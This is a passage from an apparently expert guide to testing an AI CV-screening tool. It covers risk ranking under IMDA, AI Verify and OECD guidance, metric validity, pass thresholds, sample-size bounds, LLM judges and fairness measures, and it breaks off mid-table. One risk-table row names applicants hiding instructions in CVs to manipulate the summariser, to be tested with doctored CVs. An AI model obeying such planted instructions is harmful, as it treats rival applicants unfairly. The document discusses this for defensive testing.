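Besides its two models, the recruitment tool includes the vendor's standing instructions to the language model (a system prompt) and may include filters on what goes in and comes out. The company that owns the language model may have published good test results for it, but those results don't cover anything the vendor added. IMDA therefore recommends starting with output testing, in which testers give the finished application realistic inputs and judge what comes out, without looking inside it. Component testing, which examines one part at a time, then helps to find the cause of a failure. It is also useful when the outputs look fine, because an application can reach a correct answer even after retrieving irrelevant documents.

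For the recruitment tool, the whole application includes the sorted list. In a list of 20,000 applicants, a three-point difference could put hundreds of people between two equally good candidates, and the recruiter may never reach the lower one. A tester who looks only at the classifier might dismiss that difference as trivial.

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, and the language model's owner may update it on its own schedule. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, the system prompt or the application's structure, and running a smaller set of tests at scheduled reviews. The test plan should therefore record the version of each part. If the language model's owner doesn't offer a fixed version, the employer should note that in the plan and test more often.

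The plan also has to specify the system's users and how they will use it. Good results on English CVs for sales jobs are weak evidence that the system will work well for nurses who apply in Polish. If a manager could foreseeably use the score to decide which existing staff to dismiss, the employer should either test that use or block it.

The Starter Kit covers only applications that generate text, so its test methods suit the summaries better than the classifier. Its advice on choosing risks and setting thresholds works for both.

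### The OECD's six steps

The guidance applies the OECD's existing standards for multinational companies to AI. Those standards are voluntary, but all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the new guidance, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI site. The guidance sorts companies into suppliers of inputs such as data and hardware, companies that take part in developing or operating AI systems, and companies that use AI in their business. The vendor of the recruitment tool belongs to the second group and the employer to the third.

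The OECD sets out six steps, which the employer might apply as follows:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management. The employer makes a senior manager responsible for the tool and defines low, medium and high risk.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms. The employer works out who could lose a job unfairly, and how.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harms. It might remove postcode from the classifier's inputs, or delay the launch.
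4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what it found and did.
6. Provide or support a remedy. It might reconsider a rejected application or pay compensation.

Most decisions about testing belong to the second step. The OECD recommends that a company quickly survey all its AI systems, for instance by questionnaire, and then look more closely at those that show signs of high risk. The recruitment tool would go straight to the closer look, because the guidance lists CV-sorting software as an example of a potentially high-risk use.

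The company then works out how it is involved in each harm, because this determines its responsibilities. A company that causes a harm should stop and put it right. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, help to remedy the damage and press its business partners to do better. One that is only linked to a harm through a business partner should use its influence over that partner. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company sells software designed to monitor workers' emails and mood. The customer has a record of union busting and uses the software to dismiss organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the product had too few safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. If a university buys the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no such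 warning. By the same reasoning, the recruitment vendor could share responsibility for unfair dismissals if it knew that customers were scoring their own staff.

Finally, the company ranks the harms by severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how hard it would be to return them to their previous position). An unfairly low score is grave for the applicant and could affect thousands of people. The harm is easier to remedy before the employer fills the job, because a successful challenge then restores the applicant's chance, while a later one probably does not.

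The OECD gives no formula for combining these factors. If one harm is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but milder, the company should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. It should also be able to show a credible process for setting priorities, preferably one that involves the people affected. A company could still easily give a low rank to a problem that is expensive to fix, so its written reasons matter more than the rank.

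### What the guidance lacks

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, lobbied for two years for stronger text and was disappointed with the result. It values the six steps, the coverage of the whole supply chain and the emphasis on consulting people affected by AI. But it criticises the guidance for not setting out, with examples, the wide range of harms that AI can do to people, workers, competition and the environment. It also wanted the guidance to explicitly address governments, including repressive ones, as users of AI, and to state clearly where other AI standards fall short on consultation and remedy. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, also criticises the lack of specific risks.

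The complaint about missing harms is fair. The employer learns from the guidance that CV-sorting may be a high-risk use, but gets very little help identifying what could go wrong. The complaint about other standards is only partly right. The OECD says in its summary that existing frameworks cover consultation and remedy less fully, although it doesn't say which frameworks or how they fall short.

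A more practical weakness is that the tables linking each step to other frameworks may not lead users to the checks they need. For identifying harms, the OECD points users of AI Verify to three of its outcomes on safety. For reducing and tracking harms, it adds security and robustness. None of these entries includes AI Verify's fairness checks, which matter most for a recruitment tool. The entry for remedy leads to checks that, in the 2025 edition, cover a privacy policy and incident notices. The OECD warns that the tables do not show that the frameworks are equivalent.

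An online tool might fix some of this. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from AusNCP, the Australian government office that promotes the OECD's business standards, announced that the tool would launch between 29 June and 3 July 2026. It would let companies compare national frameworks with the OECD's guidance. OECD Watch expected it to include worked cases for specific risks and kinds of user. It is unclear whether the tool has launched, so a company should plan to do this work itself.

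### A ranked list for the recruitment tool

AI Verify has its own method for judging how much a system matters, which it calls an assessment of materiality. Process 4.2.1 of the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* lists eight dimensions but gives no scale or weights for them, and doesn't explain how "probability of harm" differs from "likelihood of threat". The table below takes the first to cover accidents and ordinary faults, and the second to cover deliberate attacks.

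| Dimension | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Substantial: the classifier learned from past hiring decisions, which may have been unfair |
| Severity of harm | High: people can lose a job |
| Likelihood of threat | Moderate: applicants have a motive to manipulate the tool and control what it reads |
| Extent of human involvement | A recruiter decides, but rarely sees low-scoring applicants |
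| Complexity of the model | High for the language model, lower for the classifier |
| Extensiveness of impact | 20,000 applications a month |
| Degree of transparency | Low for applicants |
| Impact on trust | High if applicants discover an unfair pattern |

Human involvement needs the most careful assessment. Vendors often say that a person makes the final decision, which seems to lower the risk. But IMDA lists high output volume as a factor that makes harm more likely even with human oversight, because reviewers get tired or start to trust the machine too much.

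The eight dimensions show that the tool as a whole deserves thorough testing. They don't show which fault to look for first. For that, the employer has to list specific harms and compare them. IMDA describes two ways to do this. A company can start from a full catalogue of AI risks and rate each one, which is safer when the stakes are high, or start from what matters to the people involved, which is faster but may need more justification later. Using both, the employer might arrive at this list:

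| Rank | Risk | Reason for the rank | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The classifier gives lower scores to some groups than to equally qualified others | Grave, widespread, likely and hard to notice | Comparison of errors across groups |
| 2 | Rejected applicants can't find out why or challenge the result | Affects almost everyone rejected and leaves other errors uncorrected | Notices, and a log of challenges |
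| 3 | Summaries omit or invent important facts | Grave, but reaches only applicants whose summaries the recruiter reads | Comparison of summaries with CVs |
| 4 | An applicant hides instructions in a CV to get a better summary | Unfair to competitors; needs some skill | Attacks with doctored CVs |
| 5 | The tool reveals one applicant's data in another's summary | Serious, but unlikely if the tool handles each CV separately | Attempts to extract data |

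Others could defend a different order. The second risk ranks high because the OECD advises companies to consider whether one risk enables others. Applicants who can't challenge a wrong score lose a chance to correct it and possibly still get the job. An employer that used only the Starter Kit's catalogue would miss this risk, because none of the catalogue's five entries (inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts) concerns explanations or appeals.

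The order also depends on whose losses count. According to IMDA, organisations generally call a risk material if a bad output could damage their reputation or get them into legal trouble, and other common considerations are effects on safety and life opportunities. CREX, a start-up that uses AI to report hotels' carbon emissions, put inaccurate figures first because they could undermine the credibility of its reports. That is sensible for CREX, because its clients want accurate figures too. In recruitment, the employer's interests differ from the applicants'. An employer thinking about its reputation might rank a leak of CVs first, because it would be embarrassing and would probably come to light. It might rank repeated low scores for older applicants below that, because those applicants may never learn that it happened to anyone else. It is better here to judge severity as the OECD does,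 by the harm to the people affected.

Undesirable content, such as insults, is not on the list because a CV summary is unlikely to contain any. IMDA still recommends a small test for risks that seem unimportant, and such a test would take the vendor very little effort.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is named after. Suppose the vendor reports a "summary accuracy" of 92 percent, based on how many words the tool's summaries share with summaries written by recruiters. It used a common metric called F1, which combines the share of the tool's words that appear in the recruiter's version with the share of the recruiter's words that appear in the tool's.

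Suppose a recruiter writes, "She does not need a work visa," and the tool writes, "She does need a work visa." All six of the tool's words appear in the recruiter's sentence, and six of the recruiter's seven words appear in the tool's, so F1 is 92 percent. If the tool had written "Already has the right to work here", which is correct, the two sentences would share only the word "work" and F1 would be 14 percent. F1 measures similarity of wording, so it can give a higher score to a mistake that could lose the applicant an interview than to a correct summary.

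IMDA notes that word overlap penalises valid paraphrases. For longer texts, it suggests instead splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. This gives two figures: precision, the share of the tool's claims that are true, and completeness, the share of the expected facts that the tool included. If a CV summary makes eight claims, all true and all among the 12 expected facts, precision is 100 percent and completeness is 67 percent. Completeness would reveal a habit of leaving out the reasons for career breaks, provided the list of expected facts includes those reasons.

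The classifier's "accuracy" has a similar problem that is harder to see. The easiest test compares its scores with more of the past hiring decisions it learned from, so it measures agreement with past recruiters. If they turned down good applicants over 50, a classifier that does the same will get a higher accuracy score than one that treats those applicants fairly. A better test would have trained assessors re-rate a sample of applications without seeing anyone's age, and compare the classifier's scores with their ratings. This costs more, and the assessors may have biases of their own, but it comes much closer to measuring suitability for the job.

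Similar problems are common in published benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored the results, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine claims based on the scores. Only about 16 percent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covered only academic benchmarks, but vendors often use these to test finished products, so a buyer shouldn't trust a benchmark just because it is well known.

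IMDA recommends public benchmarks only where they are well designed and represent the application's context. Its list of suggested benchmarks has no entry for biased decisions, because the definition of fairness and the acceptable outcomes differ for each use. The employer will have to build that test itself or pay someone to do it.

Both larger frameworks briefly mention construct validity. The OECD recommends testing the metrics themselves. Process 4.10.1 of the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* suggests demonstrating construct validity for each metric, but only for systems at an experimental stage, and the evidence it requires is a record of the organisation's considerations and policy. A more useful check is to run the metric on outputs whose quality is already known. If the vendor had scored ten good summaries and ten with a fact deliberately reversed, it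 would have discovered the visa problem in an hour.

### Setting the threshold

The Starter Kit defines baseline safety and reliability as meeting the thresholds that an organisation has set for its application. IMDA says that no single baseline could apply to every application. A medical diagnosis needs more accuracy than a reply to a general customer enquiry, and an invented fact does less damage in a poem than in an immigration screening tool. IMDA is right about this, but it makes the word "passed" almost meaningless on its own, because two employers could get identical results from testing the same recruitment tool and still reach opposite verdicts if they had set different thresholds.

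IMDA describes two main kinds of threshold. One is a hard gate, a limit that the application must not breach even rarely, because the harm is severe or irreversible or because a regulation sets the limit. For illegal content, the threshold on a benchmark test should be zero failures. For the recruitment tool, the employer might set a hard gate against revealing one applicant's data to anyone handling another's application.

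If there is no obvious absolute limit, an organisation can compare the application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. The right comparison depends on the risk. Human performance works well for summaries. The employer could have recruiters summarise 200 CVs, count their serious errors and require the tool to make no more than they did. But comparing the tool with recruiters would be a mistake when testing for unfair scores, because the recruiters' own past bias would become the pass mark.

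IMDA also allows an organisation to set a threshold from a quick sample test when it has no other reference point. This is the weakest option because the threshold will only reflect how the tool already performs. If the tool makes serious errors in 6 percent of the sample, a threshold of 6 percent will look realistic. A sample can help to show whether a test works, but the organisation should base the threshold on how much harm is tolerable.

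Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, runs up to 1,600 prompts. By default, it requires 95 percent of responses to be safe, on the reasoning that most users are harmless and no application can resist every clever attack. But a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. After testing, it advises tightening a threshold if the remaining failures are worse than expected, and allows relaxing it if they are minor or if other safeguards catch them. Any change needs evidence and a written record. Allowing teams to relax a threshold is reasonable but easy to abuse, because a team with a launch date can nearly always find a safeguard to point to. A sensible rule is to report the result against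 the original threshold first, with the revised threshold and the reason for the change next to it.

Neither Singapore document requires approval by someone independent. Process 4.2.1 of the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* sends the materiality assessment to those accountable for the system, such as a governance committee, the system's owner and reviewers. For the recruitment tool, the vendor can propose thresholds, since it knows what is technically possible. The employer should approve them, because its use of the tool creates the risk. Within the employer, a risk or governance committee should make the decision, not the manager whose budget depends on the launch. The committee should first hear from people who can speak for applicants, such as a trade union or a disability group. No one should see results until the committee has issued a dated approval that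 specifies the metric, the test set, the sample size and the rule for declaring a pass.

### What 300 clean results prove

The rule for declaring a pass has to allow for chance. If testers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample might happen to include only good summaries.

To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, call it p. The chance that one summary is good is 1 − p, and the chance that 300 independent summaries are all good is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

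(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If the true rate were higher than that, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here also gives 1 percent (3/300). For an employer with 20,000 applications a month, a 1 percent rate would mean 200 bad summaries a month. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes.

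| Summaries checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 20,000 summaries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,160 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are fine for finding common faults, but a perfect score on 50 prompts is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 percent. Finding rare faults takes far more prompts. IMDA's guide estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but it would take about 92,000. With 10,000, testers would have only a 63 percent chance of seeing even one such failure.

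The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 100 CVs three times each does not give 300 independent trials, because if the model makes an error on a CV once, it will probably do so again. Synthetic CVs, which IMDA suggests when real data is scarce, can have the same problem if they all come from a few originals. An overall figure can also hide how little the test covered a particular group. If only 15 of the 300 applicants had career breaks, finding no failures among them would still leave an upper bound of 18 percent on the failure rate for that group.

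Now suppose the committee set a limit of 2 percent and wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below it. With 300 summaries, the tool can make at most one error, since two would push the upper bound just over 2 percent. This protects applicants but is harsh on the vendor, because a tool with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass only about one time in five. With 1,500 summaries, the committee could allow up to 20 errors, and the same tool would pass about nine times in ten, so a vendor confident in its product should welcome a larger test.

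### When a language model does the marking

Checking 1,500 summaries by hand is slow, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of the system under test. IMDA warns that such judges can favour longer answers, give different verdicts on different runs and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. It recommends that human experts check a sample of the judge's scores, especially when the stakes are high. Testers can also use that sample to correct the judge's overall figure.

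Suppose human checks show that the judge catches 80 percent of bad summaries and clears 95 percent of good ones. It then flags 8 percent of all the summaries in the main test. The flags are a mixture of bad summaries it caught and good ones it flagged by mistake. If p is the true share of bad summaries:

0.08 = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

0.03 = 0.75 × p, so p = 0.04

The true rate is 4 percent, half the judge's figure. In a test of 1,000 summaries, 40 would be bad, and the judge would catch 32 of them and miss eight. It would also flag 48 of the 960 good ones, so 48 of its 80 flags would be false alarms. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

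Without the correction, a tool could fail the test even though it meets a 5 percent limit. The judge can also flag too few summaries. If a quarter of them were bad, it would flag just under 24 percent.

The corrected figure depends heavily on how precisely the testers have measured the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge cleared 95 percent of a sample of 200 good summaries. The margin of error is then about plus or minus three percentage points. If the judge's true clearance rate for good summaries is 98 percent, the corrected rate of bad summaries is 7.7 percent. If it is only 92 percent, good summaries alone would produce an 8 percent flag rate, and the corrected rate falls to zero. A range from zero to 7.7 percent is too wide for the committee to tell whether the system meets a 2 percent limit. When bad outputs are rare, testers should spend most of their human effort on good summaries,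 because a small error in the false alarm rate changes the result more than a similar error in the rate of missed bad summaries.

Testers must also measure the judge's error rates on material like the material it will mark. A judge that works well on short CVs may miss more errors in a ten-page academic CV, and a judge built on the same language model as the tool may mark the tool's mistakes as correct. Testers should measure these rates again whenever the judge's model or the tool's model changes, and separately for any group whose results they intend to report. The correction fixes only the overall rate, so someone still has to read the flagged summaries to find which applicants the tool summarised incorrectly.

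## Testing for fairness

Clause 1.2 calls for fairness, but the OECD doesn't define it there or suggest how to measure it, so a tester has to choose a definition before testing. Testing for fairness has five steps: name the groups to compare, choose a definition of fairness, collect outcomes, compute the measures, and decide whether the results are acceptable. The tester should choose the definition before seeing the results, for the same reason that thresholds should be set beforehand.

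### Naming the groups

Under process 7.6.1 of the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, an organisation identifies the privileged and unprivileged groups for each sensitive feature where feasible, guided by national rules such as the UK's Equality Act. The framework's examples of sensitive features leave out age and disability, but both belong on the list for a recruitment tool. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to employers. The meta-analysis found that discrimination against older candidates and candidates with disabilities was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

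The test is still necessary if these features are removed from the applications, since other details can reveal them. IMDA gives the example of a CV that mentions completing National Service, which implies that the applicant is a Singaporean man. The employer therefore needs to know which groups applicants belong to for testing, even if the classifier never receives that information.

### Four ways to compare two groups

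Suppose the employer tests the recruitment tool on 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Trained assessors, who don't see the tool's scores, judge which applicants are qualified. An applicant counts as shortlisted if the score is high enough for the recruiter to look at the application. The assessors have to judge the rejected applicants as well, or nobody will know how many qualified ones the tool missed.

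| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted (true positives, TP) | 156 | 78 |
| Qualified, not shortlisted (false negatives, FN) | 84 | 42 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted (false positives, FP) | 24 | 6 |
| Unqualified, not shortlisted (true negatives, TN) | 336 | 274 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

Each of the common fairness measures compares a rate computed from these counts. "Parity" means that the rate is the same in both groups.

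| Rate | Formula | Question it answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | How many applicants get through? | 30% | 21% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | How many qualified applicants get through? | 65% | 65% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | How many unqualified applicants get through? | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | How many shortlisted applicants are qualified? | 86.7% | 92.9% |

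The selection-rate ratio, also called disparate impact or the impact ratio, divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. Here it is 21/30, or 0.70.

The four comparisons lead to different verdicts on the same tool. The tool shortlists a smaller share of applicants from group B than from group A. Qualified applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, but unqualified applicants from group A are three times as likely to be shortlisted as unqualified applicants from group B. Shortlisted applicants from group B are more often qualified than those from group A, which may mean that the tool applies a stricter standard to group B.

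IMDA lists ten fairness metrics in AI Verify's toolkit, but some are equivalent. If 65 percent of qualified applicants are accepted, 35 percent are rejected, so requiring equal true positive rates across groups is the same as requiring equal false negative rates. Counting each equivalent pair once leaves six metrics.

### Choosing a measure

Process 7.5.1 suggests a fairness decision tree, a short series of questions that leads to a metric. In its guide to the tree, the AI Verify Foundation uses three questions. What does the organisation consider fair: equal representation, or a focus on correct or on wrong predictions? Whose situation matters most, for example qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who receive one? Does the final decision depend heavily on the model? The Foundation works through a job application model whose owner cares most about correct predictions,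 wants qualified people to receive the opportunity and has a human make the decision. The answers lead to true positive rate parity. (The formulas in IMDA's Starter Kit are safer to use than the definitions in this guide, which has false positive and false negative rate parity the wrong way round.)

The last question is difficult for the recruitment tool. IMDA recommends true positive rate parity if a human reviews the recommendations, because the reviewer can catch unqualified people who slip through. Without a reviewer, it suggests predictive value parity, so that the model's recommendations are equally reliable for each group. Here a recruiter makes the decision but rarely sees anyone with a low score, so they can correct a false positive by turning down a weak candidate on the shortlist but can't correct a false negative. Leaving out qualified people is therefore the tool's most serious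 uncorrected error, and true positive rate parity is the better main measure.

CSIRO's *Fairness Assessor*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, supports this choice if false positives do little harm to the system's users and the definition of a positive outcome is itself free of bias. The first condition holds well enough in recruitment, where a false positive takes up a few minutes of the recruiter's time or perhaps an interview, but the second may well not hold.

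A tree shows the reasons for a choice, but those reasons still depend on the values of whoever answers its questions. Cheng writes in *What is the Fairness Tree?* that a similar tool from Carnegie Mellon University is meant to help organisations find metrics that match their "equity goals". Organisations need to have those goals before they use it. An employer worried about wasted interviews could answer differently from an applicant and end up with predictive value parity. Process 7.7.1 recommends consulting affected communities on the definition of fairness where feasible, and the best time to do that is before anyone answers the tree's questions.

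### Why the measures conflict

In the example, the base rate, meaning the proportion of applicants who are qualified, is 40 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. Even a perfect tool, which shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else, would select the groups at these rates, so its selection-rate ratio would be 0.75.

For a tool that does make mistakes, the other three measures conflict as well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them in one equation, where p is the base rate:

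FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this gives 0.667 × 0.154 × 0.65 = 0.067, and for group B 0.429 × 0.077 × 0.65 = 0.021, as in the table. If the vendor adjusts the tool so that the predictive value for group B is also 86.7 percent and the true positive rate stays at 65 percent, group B's false positive rate has to be 0.429 × 0.154 × 0.65, or 4.3 percent, which is still below group A's 6.7 percent. The vendor could instead equalise the false positive rates by shortlisting about 19 unqualified applicants from group B instead of six, but the predictive value for that group would fall to about 80 percent. When base rates differ, no useful tool can equalise the predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate unless it never shortlists an unqualified applicant.

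Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and because these rates differed, a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

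Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70 percent are qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
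- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, call the average score of qualified people y and that of unqualified people x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But x has to equal 0.667 × (1 − y) in group A and 0.429 × (1 − y) in group B. That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can all nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so the employer would face the same constraint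 if it went back to human recruiters.

A principle that requires only "fairness" therefore can't settle the kind of disagreement Mittelstadt described. The vendor can point to the equal 65 percent and the critic to the ratio of 0.70, and neither contradicts clause 1.2. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so the reason for choosing a measure must concern the job and the people affected. She also notes that equal selection rates suit employment better than criminal justice, because law or regulation may require employers to aim for them.

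The theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but the employer can still reduce the gap on the measure it has chosen. It should also publish the eight counts behind the rates, so that readers who prefer another definition of fairness can calculate the results themselves.

### What a ratio of 0.70 proves

The usual threshold for the selection-rate ratio is 0.8. It comes from US guidelines on employee selection in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still constitute adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

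The rule's legal status may be changing. The National Law Review reported that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. The EEOC said this would not affect how other agencies interpret them. An American employer should check its current status before relying on the rule.

Whatever its legal force, the mark is hard to apply to 1,000 applicants. If they are a sample of the people the tool will score in future, chance affects the ratio. The usual method works with the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error is:

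√((1 − 0.21)/84 + (1 − 0.30)/180) ≈ 0.115

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.70 / e^(1.96 × 0.115) to 0.70 × e^(1.96 × 0.115), or about 0.56 to 0.88. It excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. But it includes 0.8, so the data don't show whether the underlying ratio is above or below that threshold. It would be correct to say that this sample fails the four-fifths rule, but overconfident to say that the tool does.

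The ratio is also easy to improve without treating anyone more fairly. Shortlisting 12 more people from group B would raise it to exactly 0.80, whether or not they were qualified. If all 12 were qualified, the group's true positive rate would rise from 65 to 75 percent. If none were, the rate would stay at 65 percent, and recruiters might come to trust the group's shortlisted candidates less.

The equal true positive rates are uncertain too. With 240 qualified applicants in one group and 120 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. Suppose the employer's risk committee had set a limit of five points. The true gap could be twice that limit even though the measured gap is zero, so the committee should call the result inconclusive and ask for more data. Reducing the margin to five points takes roughly 700 qualified applicants per group, which at these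 base rates means assessing about 1,750 people from group A and 2,330 from group B. An employer with 20,000 applications a month has enough applicants for that, and the main demand would be on the assessors' time.

### Labels that carry past bias

True positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values all depend on who counts as qualified, and assessors' judgements can be biased just as past hiring decisions can.

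Suppose the assessors wrongly marked 40 qualified people in group B as unqualified, perhaps because they undervalued foreign degrees. The group would then have 160 qualified applicants instead of 120, and its base rate would be 40 percent, the same as group A's. Even if all 84 people the tool shortlisted from group B were qualified, the group's true positive rate would be 84/160, or 52.5 percent, compared with 65 percent for group A. The reported rates were equal, but the actual gap would be at least 12.5 points.

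The selection-rate ratio doesn't use the labels, so it is still 0.70 after this correction. This is a good reason to report it even when true positive rate parity is the main measure. If the ratio is low but the true positive rates are equal, either the base rates really differ or the labels are biased, and the employer should find out which. It could ask a second panel to re-rate some of the group B applicants marked as unqualified. It could also check whether each requirement is necessary for the job. Job performance can also be evidence, but only about people the employer hired.

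IMDA distinguishes algorithmic fairness, which compares outputs with the labels, from ethical fairness, which includes whether the labels themselves were fair. Its tests cover only algorithmic fairness. An employer that reports only parity metrics therefore doesn't address whether the labels were fair, which an applicant from group B would probably dispute first.

### Missing data, small groups and intersecting groups

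Many employers don't know which groups their applicants belong to, and those in the United States may soon have less reason to collect such data. A rule proposed in July (EEOC, 2026) would end the requirement to file EEO-1 and related reports on the make-up of workforces. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have supplied the figures for this test, but employers that no longer have to file them may stop keeping demographic records altogether.

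The most reliable way to find out which demographic groups applicants belong to is to ask them. The employer should explain why it is asking, make answering voluntary, and store the answers where recruiters can't see them. Some people will decline, and they may differ from those who answer, so the employer should report their number and selection rate separately.

Guessing people's groups from their names is easier, but it tends to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a program guesses correctly for 80 percent of the people in each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets shortlisted. Of the 440 people it assigns to group B, 120 really belong to group A. The apparent selection rate is 23.5 percent for those 440 people and 28.7 percent for the 560 it assigns to group A. The true ratio of 0.70 appears as 0.82, which is above the customary threshold of 0.80.

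Dividing applicants into intersecting groups quickly makes each group small. Two genders, six ethnic groups and three age bands produce 36 combinations. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly, each combination would have about 28 people, of whom ten might be qualified. If the tool shortlisted six of those ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true positive rate would run from about 26 to 88 percent, which is too wide to base a decision on. Comparing 35 combinations with the remaining one also creates false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, one or two comparisons would look significant on average even if the tool treated everyone alike.

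The employer could pool several months of applications if the tool hasn't changed in that time. It could also take advice from people who know where discrimination is likely and choose a few combinations in advance, such as older women or disabled applicants from ethnic minorities. For combinations that still have too few applicants, it should publish the counts and say that the test was inconclusive, because merging them into a larger group would hide the problem.

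### Parity and perturbation tests for language models

The counts above are easy to get because the classifier produces a number. A CV summary is text, so the tester has to turn it into a decision before comparing groups. IMDA's Starter Kit describes two kinds of test for this.

Parity testing applies the same group measures to a language model application. The employer could have recruiters read only the summaries and mark each applicant "interview" or "don't interview". Testers would then compare those decisions with the judgements assessors made from the full CVs. If recruiters mark qualified women "don't interview" more often than qualified men, the summaries may leave out something that matters more for women. The test needs group data, trustworthy labels and enough qualified and unqualified people in each group. IMDA also recommends repeated runs. If the same input keeps producing different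 outcomes, the vendor should fix that before anyone interprets the differences between groups.

In perturbation testing, IMDA's name for counterfactual checks, testers change a detail that should not matter and see whether the output changes. This needs no labels or demographic data, so it is useful when parity testing is impossible. Testers can change stated details such as gender, indirect cues such as a mention of pregnancy or caring responsibilities, or combinations of cues. The main metric is the flip rate, the percentage of decisions that change. Testers can also measure how far a score moves, and they should read some of the output text, because the reasons can become stereotyped even when the decision stays the same.

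Changing only the names on CVs might not reveal that the recruitment tool's language model leaves out explanations for career breaks. Testers should therefore also vary the explanation in the same CV (caring for a child, illness, travel, none) and check which explanations the summary keeps.

One case in the Starter Kit shows why the two tests need different thresholds. The assurance company Asenion tested a tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, that scores candidates' interview answers. Asenion used synthetic candidates who gave identical answers but differed in gender and race, and judged the scores by the four-fifths rule, with New York City's audit law in mind. A threshold of 0.8 is far too lenient for identical answers. Real groups may differ in their qualifications, so a selection ratio of 0.9 could arise without bias. When the answers are the same, the ratio should be 1 apart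 from random variation, and 0.9 would be strong evidence of bias if the sample was large enough.

### What studies of hiring have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a perturbation test on 14 language models. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen.

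| Model | Gap in "yes" rates, white minus Black names (percentage points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
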